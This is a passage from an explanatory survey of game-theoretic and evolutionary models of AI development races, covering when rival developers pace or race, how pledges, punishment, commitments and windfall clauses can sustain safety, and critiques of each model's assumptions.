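Faster safety progress favours pacing. If the safety threshold in the example rose at a speed of 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04, and firms facing a hazard of 0.08 would no longer have a racing equilibrium. If the speed were only 0.1, the cutoffs would be 0.09 and 0.18, and the same firms would have only a racing equilibrium. Firms therefore have the least self-interested reason to pace when safety research is slow, which is also when pacing would require the most restraint.

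A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience favours pacing only if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. A larger rival effect, *β*, lowers the cutoff for pacing because fiercer competition makes a joint slowdown more valuable. It does not change the cutoff at which racing stops being an equilibrium, because it gives a firm no more reason to slow down alone. With *β* at 0.15 instead of 0.10, the range in which pacing and racing are both equilibria would begin at 0.025 and still end at 0.10.

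Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Suppose that the hazard is 0.08 everywhere above the threshold and that two equally advanced firms are already above it. The formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* imply that they will pause only if the threshold will catch up within about 2.3 years, which means they can be at most about 1.1 years of full-speed development ahead of it. If they are further ahead, they race, because each year of waiting means another year of danger and lost growth. They would have paced had they started at the threshold.

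Firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted the harm to other people, as in the payoff version of ethics in the opening section, pacing would be easier to sustain. In the example, moral concern would have the same effect as a higher hazard. At a hazard of 0.04, each developer would need to count the disaster as somewhat worse than its own commercial loss to prefer joint pacing.

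The model leaves out costs and differences between firms that could change the result. It assumes that development is free, that both firms have the same top speed, and that neither can speed up safety research. With more than two firms, each would also have to watch more rivals. The numbers in the example are not estimates of the real hazard, which nobody has measured.

### Hidden capabilities and missing trust

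AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk only after a fixed delay *L*. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival can respond. If the rival then races at the same top speed, it never closes the gap.

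Pacing fails at any delay, however short, if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any delay if it is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the two, the paper finds a longest delay at which pacing can survive, provided the hazard rate always stays below the upper cutoff. In the example, that delay is about one year at a constant hazard of 0.055, about two years at 0.06 and about eight years at 0.08. These delays are long because profits in the example change slowly. If every rate were ten times higher, the two-year limit would fall to less than three months.

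Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator. Rivals then have less reason to race out of fear that a firm is hiding progress.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two firms that develop at full speed until they stop and cannot resume afterwards. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which the danger of another step outweighs its profits even for a firm whose rival has stopped.

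This result can fail if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, it takes the other firm's customers and keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium. In one of the paper's illustrations, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster in a continuing race. As long as each firm was certain that its rival was rational, the two would then race until disaster only if news travelled very slowly.

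The problem becomes harder when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. If it is weak, a rational firm gains by stopping first, because its rival will probably follow.

More transparency does not always help. A rational rival responds faster, but it also becomes less risky to keep racing until the rival has proved that it will stop. In the paper's illustration, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Two rational firms can still stop together if news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 times that wait, each prefers to hold out for confirmation, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.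 Below 0.6, the news arrives soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

An 8% chance is enough only because the illustration assumes a danger that is extreme relative to how much firms discount the future. The result still implies that partial monitoring can be worse than none if firms rely on a common stopping date. Requiring both firms to stop on a set date, whether or not either has seen the other stop, removes the option of waiting for proof only if both can bind themselves to that date.

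### When a shared disaster does not deter anyone

The models in these papers make a greater danger favour restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the revised version of the December 2025 paper on the "suicide region", reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players race to deploy AGI. The leader deploys it at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, and otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

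Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A player prefers to lead when leading has a higher payoff than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the player deploys when *πV* exceeds *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that *π* is one half, *V* is 60, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. The leader's expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and the follower's is −50. Each player would rather lead, even though deployment has a negative expected value for both. If *D* doubles to 200, their expected payoffs fall to −80 and −100, and leading is still better by 20.

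With these costs and risks, a player deploys once *V* exceeds 20, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds 120. The range between those values is the suicide region. When *D* doubles, the upper limit rises to 220 while the lower one stays at 20. A greater disaster therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster, which is the only reason the follower's payoff includes the disaster. If neither player deployed, both would get 0 in the example, which is better than −30. A player that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait as well, and the size of the disaster would matter again. If the model allows both players to wait, the example is a stag hunt.

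Tan explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way, whereas countries in the earlier model by Abraham and colleagues can still choose to cooperate. His comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this assumption matters. If a player who waits survives and so gets a payoff of about 0, the value needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage a war would cause.

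In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's restraint can change both its rival's behaviour and the danger. Firms that pace together avoid the disaster, and a leader can postpone the danger by slowing even if its rival keeps racing. In Tan's model, restraint can change neither. His model describes the last moments of a race, when another developer is ready to deploy and nobody can stop it. It is less suited to earlier years, when developers can still observe and respond to one another.

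Tan accepts part of this distinction. If reliable monitoring shows a leader that its rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can go back to weighing the value of deployment against the risk. But he warns that monitoring may also lead a lagging player to rush out an unsafe system when it learns that its rival is almost ready.

Mistrust can turn the risk of disaster into a reason to race. If a player thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, deploying first lowers the expected loss from disaster by a tenth of *D*. With *D* at 100, this reduction of 10 offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy a system of almost any positive value. If both players think their own system is safer, each sees racing as a way to protect the world, and a larger *D* makes both more eager to race. The same formula implies that a player who trusts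 its rival's safeguards more than its own would hold back.

Tan notes that AI development in the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster, which he considers consistent with his model. However, developers would behave the same way if they thought the hazard was too low to justify pacing, or if they preferred pacing but were stuck in a racing equilibrium. A warning that convinced everyone of a much higher hazard would better distinguish these explanations. In Tan's model, it would leave the race unchanged or speed it up, whereas in the model of a rising safety threshold it could make pacing possible.

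### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

These models show when restraint can last, but not how strong the temptation to abandon it is. Gan estimates that temptation in his scenario of three companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each company decides only once, for the whole period, what share of its computing power to use for capability research, so none can retaliate if a rival speeds up. His figures therefore describe the temptation that a threat of retaliation would have to overcome.

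Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over the whole period, before a company accepts it. Companies that chose a common pace for their joint benefit would accept a month of delay for a fall of 0.25 percentage points, which offsets their loss from receiving profits a month later. A racing company demands a fall of about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much.

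He divides the 8.3 points into three parts:

- **Discounting** accounts for 0.25 points, as it would under a common pace.
- **Harm to others** adds 0.50 points, because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates.
- **The contest for the prize** adds 7.5 points, because arriving earlier improves a company's chance of becoming the commercial leader.

The contest looks overwhelmingly important in this division, but part of its effect comes from the neglected harm. A month's head start is worth 2.5 points to a company because it improves the company's chance of winning. The company counts only a third of the danger, so the danger must be three times as large to offset that gain. If each company counted all the danger it created, it would demand only 2.75 points for a month of delay, even with the contest in place.

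| What drives the companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and neglected harm | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neglected harm only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common pace) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common pace. If the neglected harm is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. Neither force alone comes close to producing the full race, so a policy that greatly weakened either could have a large effect.

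The size of the contest effect is also less certain than these figures suggest. Gan chose a value for a head start that makes racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. He did not measure how much a head start is worth to an AI company. The 7.5 points are therefore the part that the other two forces do not explain.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing company demands 1.7 points for a month of delay, about seven times the common-pace figure, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and neglected harm alone would push companies past the assumed level of research, so the contest would explain none of it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed race and should be lower than his figure.

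In this model, one company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, but much less than a common rule would. If a single company cuts its capability research to the common-pace level, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the same restraint by all three would bring. However, rivals speed up in response to small acts of restraint if the prize for leadership is small enough compared with what every surviving company keeps.

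Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, so a racing company still demands 8.3 points for a month of delay. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from customer services. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% if they also agreed on a common pace.

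Audits could have more effect in a race where companies can respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, learning of a rival's internal progress earlier can make pacing possible even without a limit on speed. The accord would have that effect only if its audits revealed such progress to competitors, and Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

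## Evolutionary models: whether careful developers are driven out

In the race models so far, developers calculate which choice will give them the highest payoff, given what their rivals will do. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow fixed strategies, and strategies with higher payoffs spread because other players copy them. These models therefore test the strongest version of the claim about competition, that careful developers disappear or give up their constraints. The number of developers stays the same, so a careful developer can disappear only by changing its strategy.

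### How copying works

John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory in 1973 with an analysis of contests between animals (Han 2022, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*). Successful strategies spread among animals through reproduction and among companies through imitation. How well a strategy does depends on how many others use it. A developer may gain much more from cutting corners when its competitors are careful than when they all cut corners too.

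Most evolutionary models of AI races use the same copying rule. A developer with payoff *f* compares itself with a randomly chosen developer whose payoff is *F*, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*F* − *f*))),

where *β* measures how strongly payoffs guide copying. With *β* at 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random. In a large population, copying favours a careful strategy over an unsafe one if the careful strategy earns more against a rival that is equally likely to use either.

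### Short races favour unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to pairs of developers racing for supremacy in a field of AI. In its main example, playing Safe costs a developer 1 per round and moves it forward one step, while playing Unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps. The two share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that always plays Unsafe risks a setback that wipes out its own earnings but does not harm its rival.

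Developers can be Always Safe, Always Unsafe or Conditionally Safe. A Conditionally Safe developer plays Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

The model measures success by the average payoff per round. If the race takes 100 steps, two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds and earn 50 per round each. An unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per round if it wins alone and 75 if it ties, before allowing for the setback. Leaving out the small market income, the payoffs are:

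| Risk of setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Strategy that copying favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 135 | 0 | 67.5 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | Safe |

At a risk of 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70% and 90% it is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which all developers are careful and another in which all are reckless. When developers copy one another, the population tends to settle on one of the two. At 70%, a developer that cuts corners against a careful rival earns 5 less than if it were careful too, but a careful developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. The second loss is larger, which pushes the population towards unsafe play.

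If unsafe developers move at speed *s*, copying favours safety only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in the example. Developers would earn more as a group if they were all safe whenever the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, competition therefore drives out safe developers even though this leaves the group poorer. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that beats the rest.

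Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. After one safe round, the conditional developer is half a step behind an unsafe rival. It then matches the rival's speed but never closes the gap, so the rival takes the whole prize.

### Long races give reciprocity time to work

If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so market income matters far more. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, and two unsafe developers each earn 2 before allowing for the setback. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4 before the setback. Copying then favours Always Safe over Always Unsafe when the risk exceeds 64%, but it favours Conditionally Safe once the risk exceeds 25%. A conditional developer loses ground to an unsafe rival in just one round, which hardly matters in so long a race, and it cooperates fully with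 other careful developers.

Part of that advantage comes from a questionable assumption. The payoff formulas assume that a conditional developer suffers no setbacks when it faces an unsafe rival, even though it cuts corners in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50% instead of 25%. Reciprocity would still protect safety better than unconditional care, but by a smaller margin.

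Detection also matters more in a long race. Suppose customers or inspectors catch an unsafe developer in half of all rounds, and it earns no market income in those rounds. Always Safe then does better at any level of risk. In a short race the same penalty changes little, because an unsafe developer that escapes damage still collects the prize.

A race that lasts for years is still short in this sense, and creates the same incentives, if companies expect winning to be worth far more than everything they sell during it.

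*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. Two developers using this strategy never become safe, since each keeps copying the other's unsafe move. The race lasts nine rounds on average, with a prize of 100. When developers strongly favour imitating strategies with higher payoffs, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. The paper also reports an online experiment in which people played the game.

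### When enforcing safety makes the racers worse off

At a risk of 10% in the short race, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each and two safe ones earn 50 each. Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would lower welfare whenever the risk is below 33%. In long races, they find that developers can be too careful. With no detection, copying favours the Conditionally Safe strategy from a risk of 25%, but the group earns more if everyone takes risks until the risk reaches 50%. They suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking between 25% and 50%.

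These recommendations depend on defining welfare as the racers' average payoff, which leaves out customers and bystanders. In the short race with a 10% risk, safety would be better overall if a setback's harm to outsiders were more than about 2.3 times the developer's own loss. At a 30% risk, harm to outsiders equal to one ninth of the developer's loss would be enough.

The short-race result also depends on counting payoffs per round. Cutting corners brings the prize sooner without making it larger, but in the model a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time is worth one and a half times as much. If developers counted their total payoff from the race instead, two unsafe ones would split the same 10,000 as two safe ones and also risk a setback. The range in which risk-taking benefits the group would almost vanish. Getting a useful technology sooner can be worth a great deal, but how much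 varies by technology.

### Punishment and the problem of who pays for it

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds careful developers that punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the punisher. It reduces unsafe behaviour in the range where developers would be better off if all were safe. But if punishing slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also reduces risk-taking when the risk is low, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

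A careful developer may leave the punishing of unsafe developers to others, which makes it a second-order free rider. Once the unsafe developers have gone, punishers and free riders earn the same, so free riders can replace punishers by chance, and unsafe developers can then return. Rewards have a similar problem. A careful developer that accepts help without giving any always earns more than one that gives it, so rewarders remain rare, although their help allows careful strategies to spread.

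Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers pledge to be safe before a short race starts. A pledge takes effect only if both rivals make it, and only developers that break one face punishment. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Makes a pledge? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, otherwise unsafe; punishes a broken pledge |
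| Non-punishing pledger | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Pledge-breaker | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

Using the payoffs above and a risk of 60%, two pledgers who keep their word earn 50 each. A pledger that meets an open risk-taker cuts corners too, and both earn 30. Open risk-takers also earn 30 against each other, so they gain nothing by refusing to pledge. Pledging works where Conditionally Safe fails because a pledger knows before the first round whether its rival has agreed to be safe, and doesn't have to fall behind to find out.

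A pledge-breaker could still earn 60 per round against a pledger that never punishes. Suppose punishment slows the pledge-breaker from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round, the punisher moves at 0.7 and wins. If it slows the punisher by a full step, the punisher stops moving and the pledge-breaker wins, but the race takes about 198 rounds, which cuts the pledge-breaker's payoff to about 20 per round. Even then, breaking a pledge has a lower payoff than openly taking risks, though Han and colleagues find that some pledge-breakers survive when punishment is inefficient.

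In the simulations, developers that openly take risks dominate when risk is low, those that pledge safety and punish violators dominate when it is intermediate, and independent safe developers dominate when it is high. Pledges avoid the side effect of general punishment because a developer that never promised to be safe can take risks without penalty. This is an advantage only if outsiders do not bear those risks.

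The results are similar when an institution, rather than a rival developer, punishes broken pledges. Weaker penalties bring less safety at intermediate risk. Developers don't have to slow down to punish each other, which removes the free-riding problem. But this is only because the model leaves out the cost of running the institution. If developers had to fund it, each could leave the payments to the others.

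Research on public goods suggests a remedy. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds in a model that a punishment fund lasts only if it also penalises cooperators who do not pay into it. Since members pay in advance, the fund can identify those cooperators even when nobody has misbehaved. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, found that most participants chose a fund over punishing one another directly when the fund also penalised non-payers. An AI safety institution would need a comparable power to penalise developers who do not pay into it.

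### Unequal connections among developers

In the models so far, any developer is equally likely to meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places around 1,000 developers in a network, where each one races against its neighbours and copies them. If every developer has the same number of neighbours, as on a grid, the results barely change. If a few developers have many more connections than the rest, unsafe play becomes much less common in short races.

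Hubs matter because a developer's payoff is its total from all its races, so a hub with many careful neighbours earns far more than they do, and they copy it. An unsafe hub earns less as its neighbours copy it. At a risk of 60%, it earns 60 from each careful neighbour but only 30 once that neighbour has become unsafe too. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that the benefit of hubs almost disappears if they divide each developer's total payoff by its number of connections. The result therefore depends on well-connected developers earning more in total.

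In another version of the model, some developers always play safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, a few of them reduce unsafe play substantially when safety is better for the group, and much less when risk-taking is better. In long races, a single developer who always plays safe at the largest hub is usually enough to make everyone safe, even when risk-taking would earn the group more.

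In a network where a few influential developers are hubs, each competing with hundreds of smaller rivals, a regulator could concentrate on those few. There is less scope for this in frontier AI, because the few leading developers all compete with one another and none is a hub of this kind.

### Copying among a handful of companies

AI companies can copy one another's release schedules and safety rules, and investors may press them to follow whichever company is growing fastest. But the models usually have at least 100 developers, and copying favours unsafe play more when there are fewer. In the short race, if five developers follow the same copying rule and race in pairs, the risk needed to favour safety rises from 78% to about 85%. If all five compete in a single race, copying favours unsafe play at any risk below 100%. This is because one unsafe developer can deprive every careful one of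 the prize, and there is no other race in which careful developers succeed and can be copied.

Imitation can also lead companies to abandon precautions they would keep if they calculated their own payoffs. At a risk of 70%, a company that calculates its payoff stays careful against a careful rival, because it earns 50 by staying careful and would earn 45 by becoming unsafe. A company that imitates success sees an unsafe rival earning 45 while it earns nothing, so it copies the rival, and both then earn 22.5. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) cites a similar result by Vega-Redondo for companies that choose how much to produce. If they imitate one another and sometimes make small mistakes, they end up producing as much as they would under perfect competition, even if there are only a few of them.

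Real companies both imitate and plan ahead, so the evolutionary results probably overstate how readily they would abandon precautions that benefit them. The predictions are also long-run averages over many copying decisions, whereas a few frontier developers may make only a handful of such decisions before their race ends.

These race models also don't treat customers as decision-makers. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds a population of users who adjust how much they trust developers. It finds that strong penalties for unsafe systems favour safe development, while weak ones can let unsafe development persist or dominate. It takes the penalties as given and does not model how regulators behave.

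### When the harm falls on everyone

In the basic model, a setback ruins only the developer that took the risk, which gives careful developers an advantage. Han and colleagues also consider a setback that destroys a careful rival's earnings. This makes care less rewarding, so more developers abandon it. But the results for short races hardly change, because a careful developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose. In long races without detection, the risk needed to favour Always Safe rises from 64% to 74% under their formulas, and the risk needed to favour Conditionally Safe rises from 25% to 50%.

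*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models AI researchers in groups, such as laboratories, who each decide whether to give something up to follow an ethical norm. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. A member's choice affects this risk only when the rest of the group is exactly one short of the number required.

Suppose a group fails unless at least half its members follow the norm, failure takes an expected 50% of each member's resources, and every other member has an even chance of following the norm. In a group of five, a member's choice is decisive 37.5% of the time, so following the norm is worthwhile if it takes less than about 19% of the member's resources. In a group of 20, the limit is about 9%. In a very large group, one member's choice is almost never decisive, and those who ignore the norm always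 do better.

Careful members do not necessarily disappear in smaller groups. LaCroix and Mohseni find that a stable mixture can form in which enough members follow the norm to prevent harm while others benefit without contributing. Universal neglect of the norm is often stable too, and it becomes more likely as the norm becomes more burdensome or requires more participants. The small number of frontier developers is therefore an advantage in this model, whereas in a winner-takes-all race it removes the careful developers that others might copy.

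LaCroix and Mohseni's model uses perceived risk, which may differ from the real risk. Developers can correct a mistaken estimate by watching others suffer survivable setbacks. A catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry would leave no one to learn from it, so developers would have to believe in the danger beforehand to show restraint.

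## Commitments, penalties and rewards that change the game

Most of the models so far take the developers' options and payoffs as given. In practice, developers, governments and customers can change both. A developer can act alone by giving up one of its options.

### Why fewer options can be an advantage

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a player can gain by limiting its own choices. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and signs an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows this and has no better offer will accept $16,000. Schelling also argued that the "right" to be sued is useful to a corporation, because few people would lend it money or sign a contract with it if the courts could not enforce its agreements.

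A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break or attaches a penalty to breaking it. It can get developers out of a prisoner's dilemma. If the two developers in the first table of the opening section choose one after the other, the second will go fast whatever the first does, because 5 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. The first expects this and goes fast too, so both get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same problem in David Hume's story of two farmers who lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's help.

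Now suppose the second developer binds itself in advance to copy the first. The first then gets 3 for being careful and 1 for going fast, so it is careful, and both get 3. The second developer gives up the chance of getting 5, but it would not have got 5 otherwise, because the first developer would not have been careful. In the stag hunt in the opening section's second table, the first developer can be careful without any such commitment, because its rival then prefers to be careful too.

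A commitment has this effect only if the rival sees and believes it before making its own choice. A commitment can also serve the opposite purpose. If mutual racing in the first table gave each developer −1 instead of 1, the first to commit irrevocably to going fast would get 5, and its rival would do best to accept 0.

### Gauthier's case for keeping agreements

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a player's character can make its promises believable without a contract. He contrasted a straightforward maximizer, which keeps an agreement only when it benefits from doing so, with a constrained maximizer, which keeps fair agreements with players it expects to keep them too, even when it could gain by cheating. The constrained maximizer protects itself against everyone else.

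Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out Gauthier's simplest argument, which assumes that all players can see one another's dispositions. Suppose exploiting a cooperative partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0. A straightforward maximizer then always gets 1/3, because nobody cooperates with it. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 whenever it meets another constrained maximizer and 1/3 otherwise, so it does better.

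Real people are harder to read. Gauthier called them translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Let *r* be the share of constrained players in the population. Let *a* be the chance that two constrained players recognise each other and cooperate, and *b* the chance that a straightforward player fools a constrained one and exploits it. Every player gets 1/3 unless one of these things happens, so the expected payoffs are

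Constrained: 1/3 + *ra*/3 − (1 − *r*)*b*/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rb*/3

The constrained player does better when

*a*/*b* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. The ratio must exceed about 2.1 if nine tenths are constrained, and 11 if only one tenth are. Gauthier's argument is therefore weakest for the company that most needs it, a careful one in a careless industry.

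A sceptic can reply that appearing moral would serve just as well as being moral, and would leave a player free to cheat. This objection would be damaging if straightforward players could imitate constrained ones perfectly, because *a* and *b* in the formula would then be equal and the ratio would be 1, which is too low whatever the share of constrained players. Gauthier answers that translucency rules out perfect imitation. As Koons (1994) puts the argument in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, a player is more likely to pass for a constrained maximizer if it really is one. Gauthier added that constrained players have a strong reason to get better at detecting cheats, since they cannot benefit from their restraint without that ability.

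The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions within Reason* (1988) why imitation might be difficult. He argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy act as commitment devices, and that they show in blushes, tone of voice and facial movements that people can't easily control. A person who feels guilty about cheating also resists small temptations that a calculating person might give in to, and so builds a good reputation over time. Frank expected some cheats to remain, because when they are rare, honest people stop checking for them and cheating becomes profitable again.

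In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) apply a related idea to single decisions. Their players cooperate because a rival might detect a plan to defect and respond to it.

A company has no facial expressions to reveal its intentions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that companies and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Employees, investors and auditors can also see plans that a single person could keep secret. But a company can replace its managers, and its disposition may change as a result.

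Gauthier's calculation also treats the share of constrained players as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may work only for a single player who joins a population of simple rule-followers. That description does not fit a small group of AI companies that choose their policies in response to one another. Even a company that benefits from having a cooperative disposition may gain by cheating when it gets the chance, unless something outside its own intentions holds it to its promise.

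### Five factors that help companies cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while all three were at OpenAI. The paper lists five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. Four correspond to the payoffs in a two-by-two game, and the fifth is trust.

Let *R* be a developer's payoff when both are careful, *T* when it alone goes fast, *S* when it alone is careful and *P* when both go fast. If *q* is the probability that its rival will be careful, Careful is the better choice when

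*q*(*R* − *T*) > (1 − *q*)(*P* − *S*).

In the opening section's stag hunt, both differences are 1, so *q* must be above 50%. The table shows how changing each payoff by 0.5 affects how much trust a developer needs.

| Factor | What changes | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | *q* itself rises | 50% |
| Shared Upside | *R* rises from 3 to 3.5 | 40% |
| Low Advantage | *T* falls from 2 to 1.5 | 40% |
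| Low Exposure | *S* rises from −3 to −2.5 | 33% |
| Shared Downside | *P* falls from −2 to −2.5 | 33% |

In the prisoner's dilemma of the first table, *R* − *T* is −2 and *P* − *S* is 1, so no amount of trust makes Careful the better choice. Trust starts to matter only if something raises *R*, lowers *T*, or does both, by more than 2 in total. Better relations between the heads of two companies would therefore help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

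### Conditional promises

A conditional commitment is a developer's promise to restrain itself as long as named rivals do the same. It works on Low Advantage because retaliation keeps a rival from profiting for long by going fast. The promise also limits how far the developer can fall behind a rival.

Two such promises do not guarantee that anyone will be careful. When each developer will be careful only if it expects the other to be, both may wait for the other to begin. Mintoff identifies this flaw in Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer and discusses a repair by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which each player considers whether the other would return cooperation if it moved second, instead of trying to predict what the other will do. An AI company's credible promise to follow a rival's lead can therefore be enough for the rival to go first. Companies could also agree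 on a starting date, or take turns making small concessions so that a developer whose rival doesn't follow loses a month rather than a year.

A developer that makes a conditional promise of restraint usually enforces the promise itself and judges whether its rivals have met the condition. It can therefore release itself by deciding that a competitor's safeguards are inadequate. A promise that requires every rival to be careful is even weaker, because the least careful company can release all the others. If rivals can hide their progress, the developer may keep restraining itself long after the condition has failed.

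### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Some pledges, which economists call assurance contracts, take effect only when enough rivals have signed. Such a contract works on Low Exposure because nobody has to be careful alone. In the first table, a developer that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs and 1 if its rival refuses, because the pledge then binds neither of them. A developer that does not sign gets 1 either way, so signing never leaves it worse off.

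With more developers, it is harder to choose how many signatures a pledge should require. If a pledge among five developers needs all five, none can benefit from the others' restraint without joining, but any one can block the pledge. If it needs only four, a single refusal no longer blocks it, but each developer would like to be the one that stays out and races against four bound rivals. If two hold out for that position, the pledge fails. A company founded after the pledge takes effect can also exploit the signatories' restraint unless the terms account for newcomers.

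The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying those who sign a pledge if too few others sign. That makes signing profitable even for a developer that doubts its rivals will sign, although someone has to fund the payment. With or without the payment, the pledge doesn't ensure that signatories keep their word once it binds them. In the evolutionary models, pledges needed to be backed by punishment, and real ones would need a court, a regulator or rivals willing to retaliate to enforce them.

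### Giving away the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, which measures how much a developer minds losing. The clause lowers enmity because the winner keeps less and the losers may also value the causes that receive the money.

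Let *t* be the share of profits that every developer pledges, and let *d* measure how much it minds seeing the money go to good causes. If *d* is 0, it values donated money as much as its own profit, and if *d* is 1, a donation is no better to it than a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

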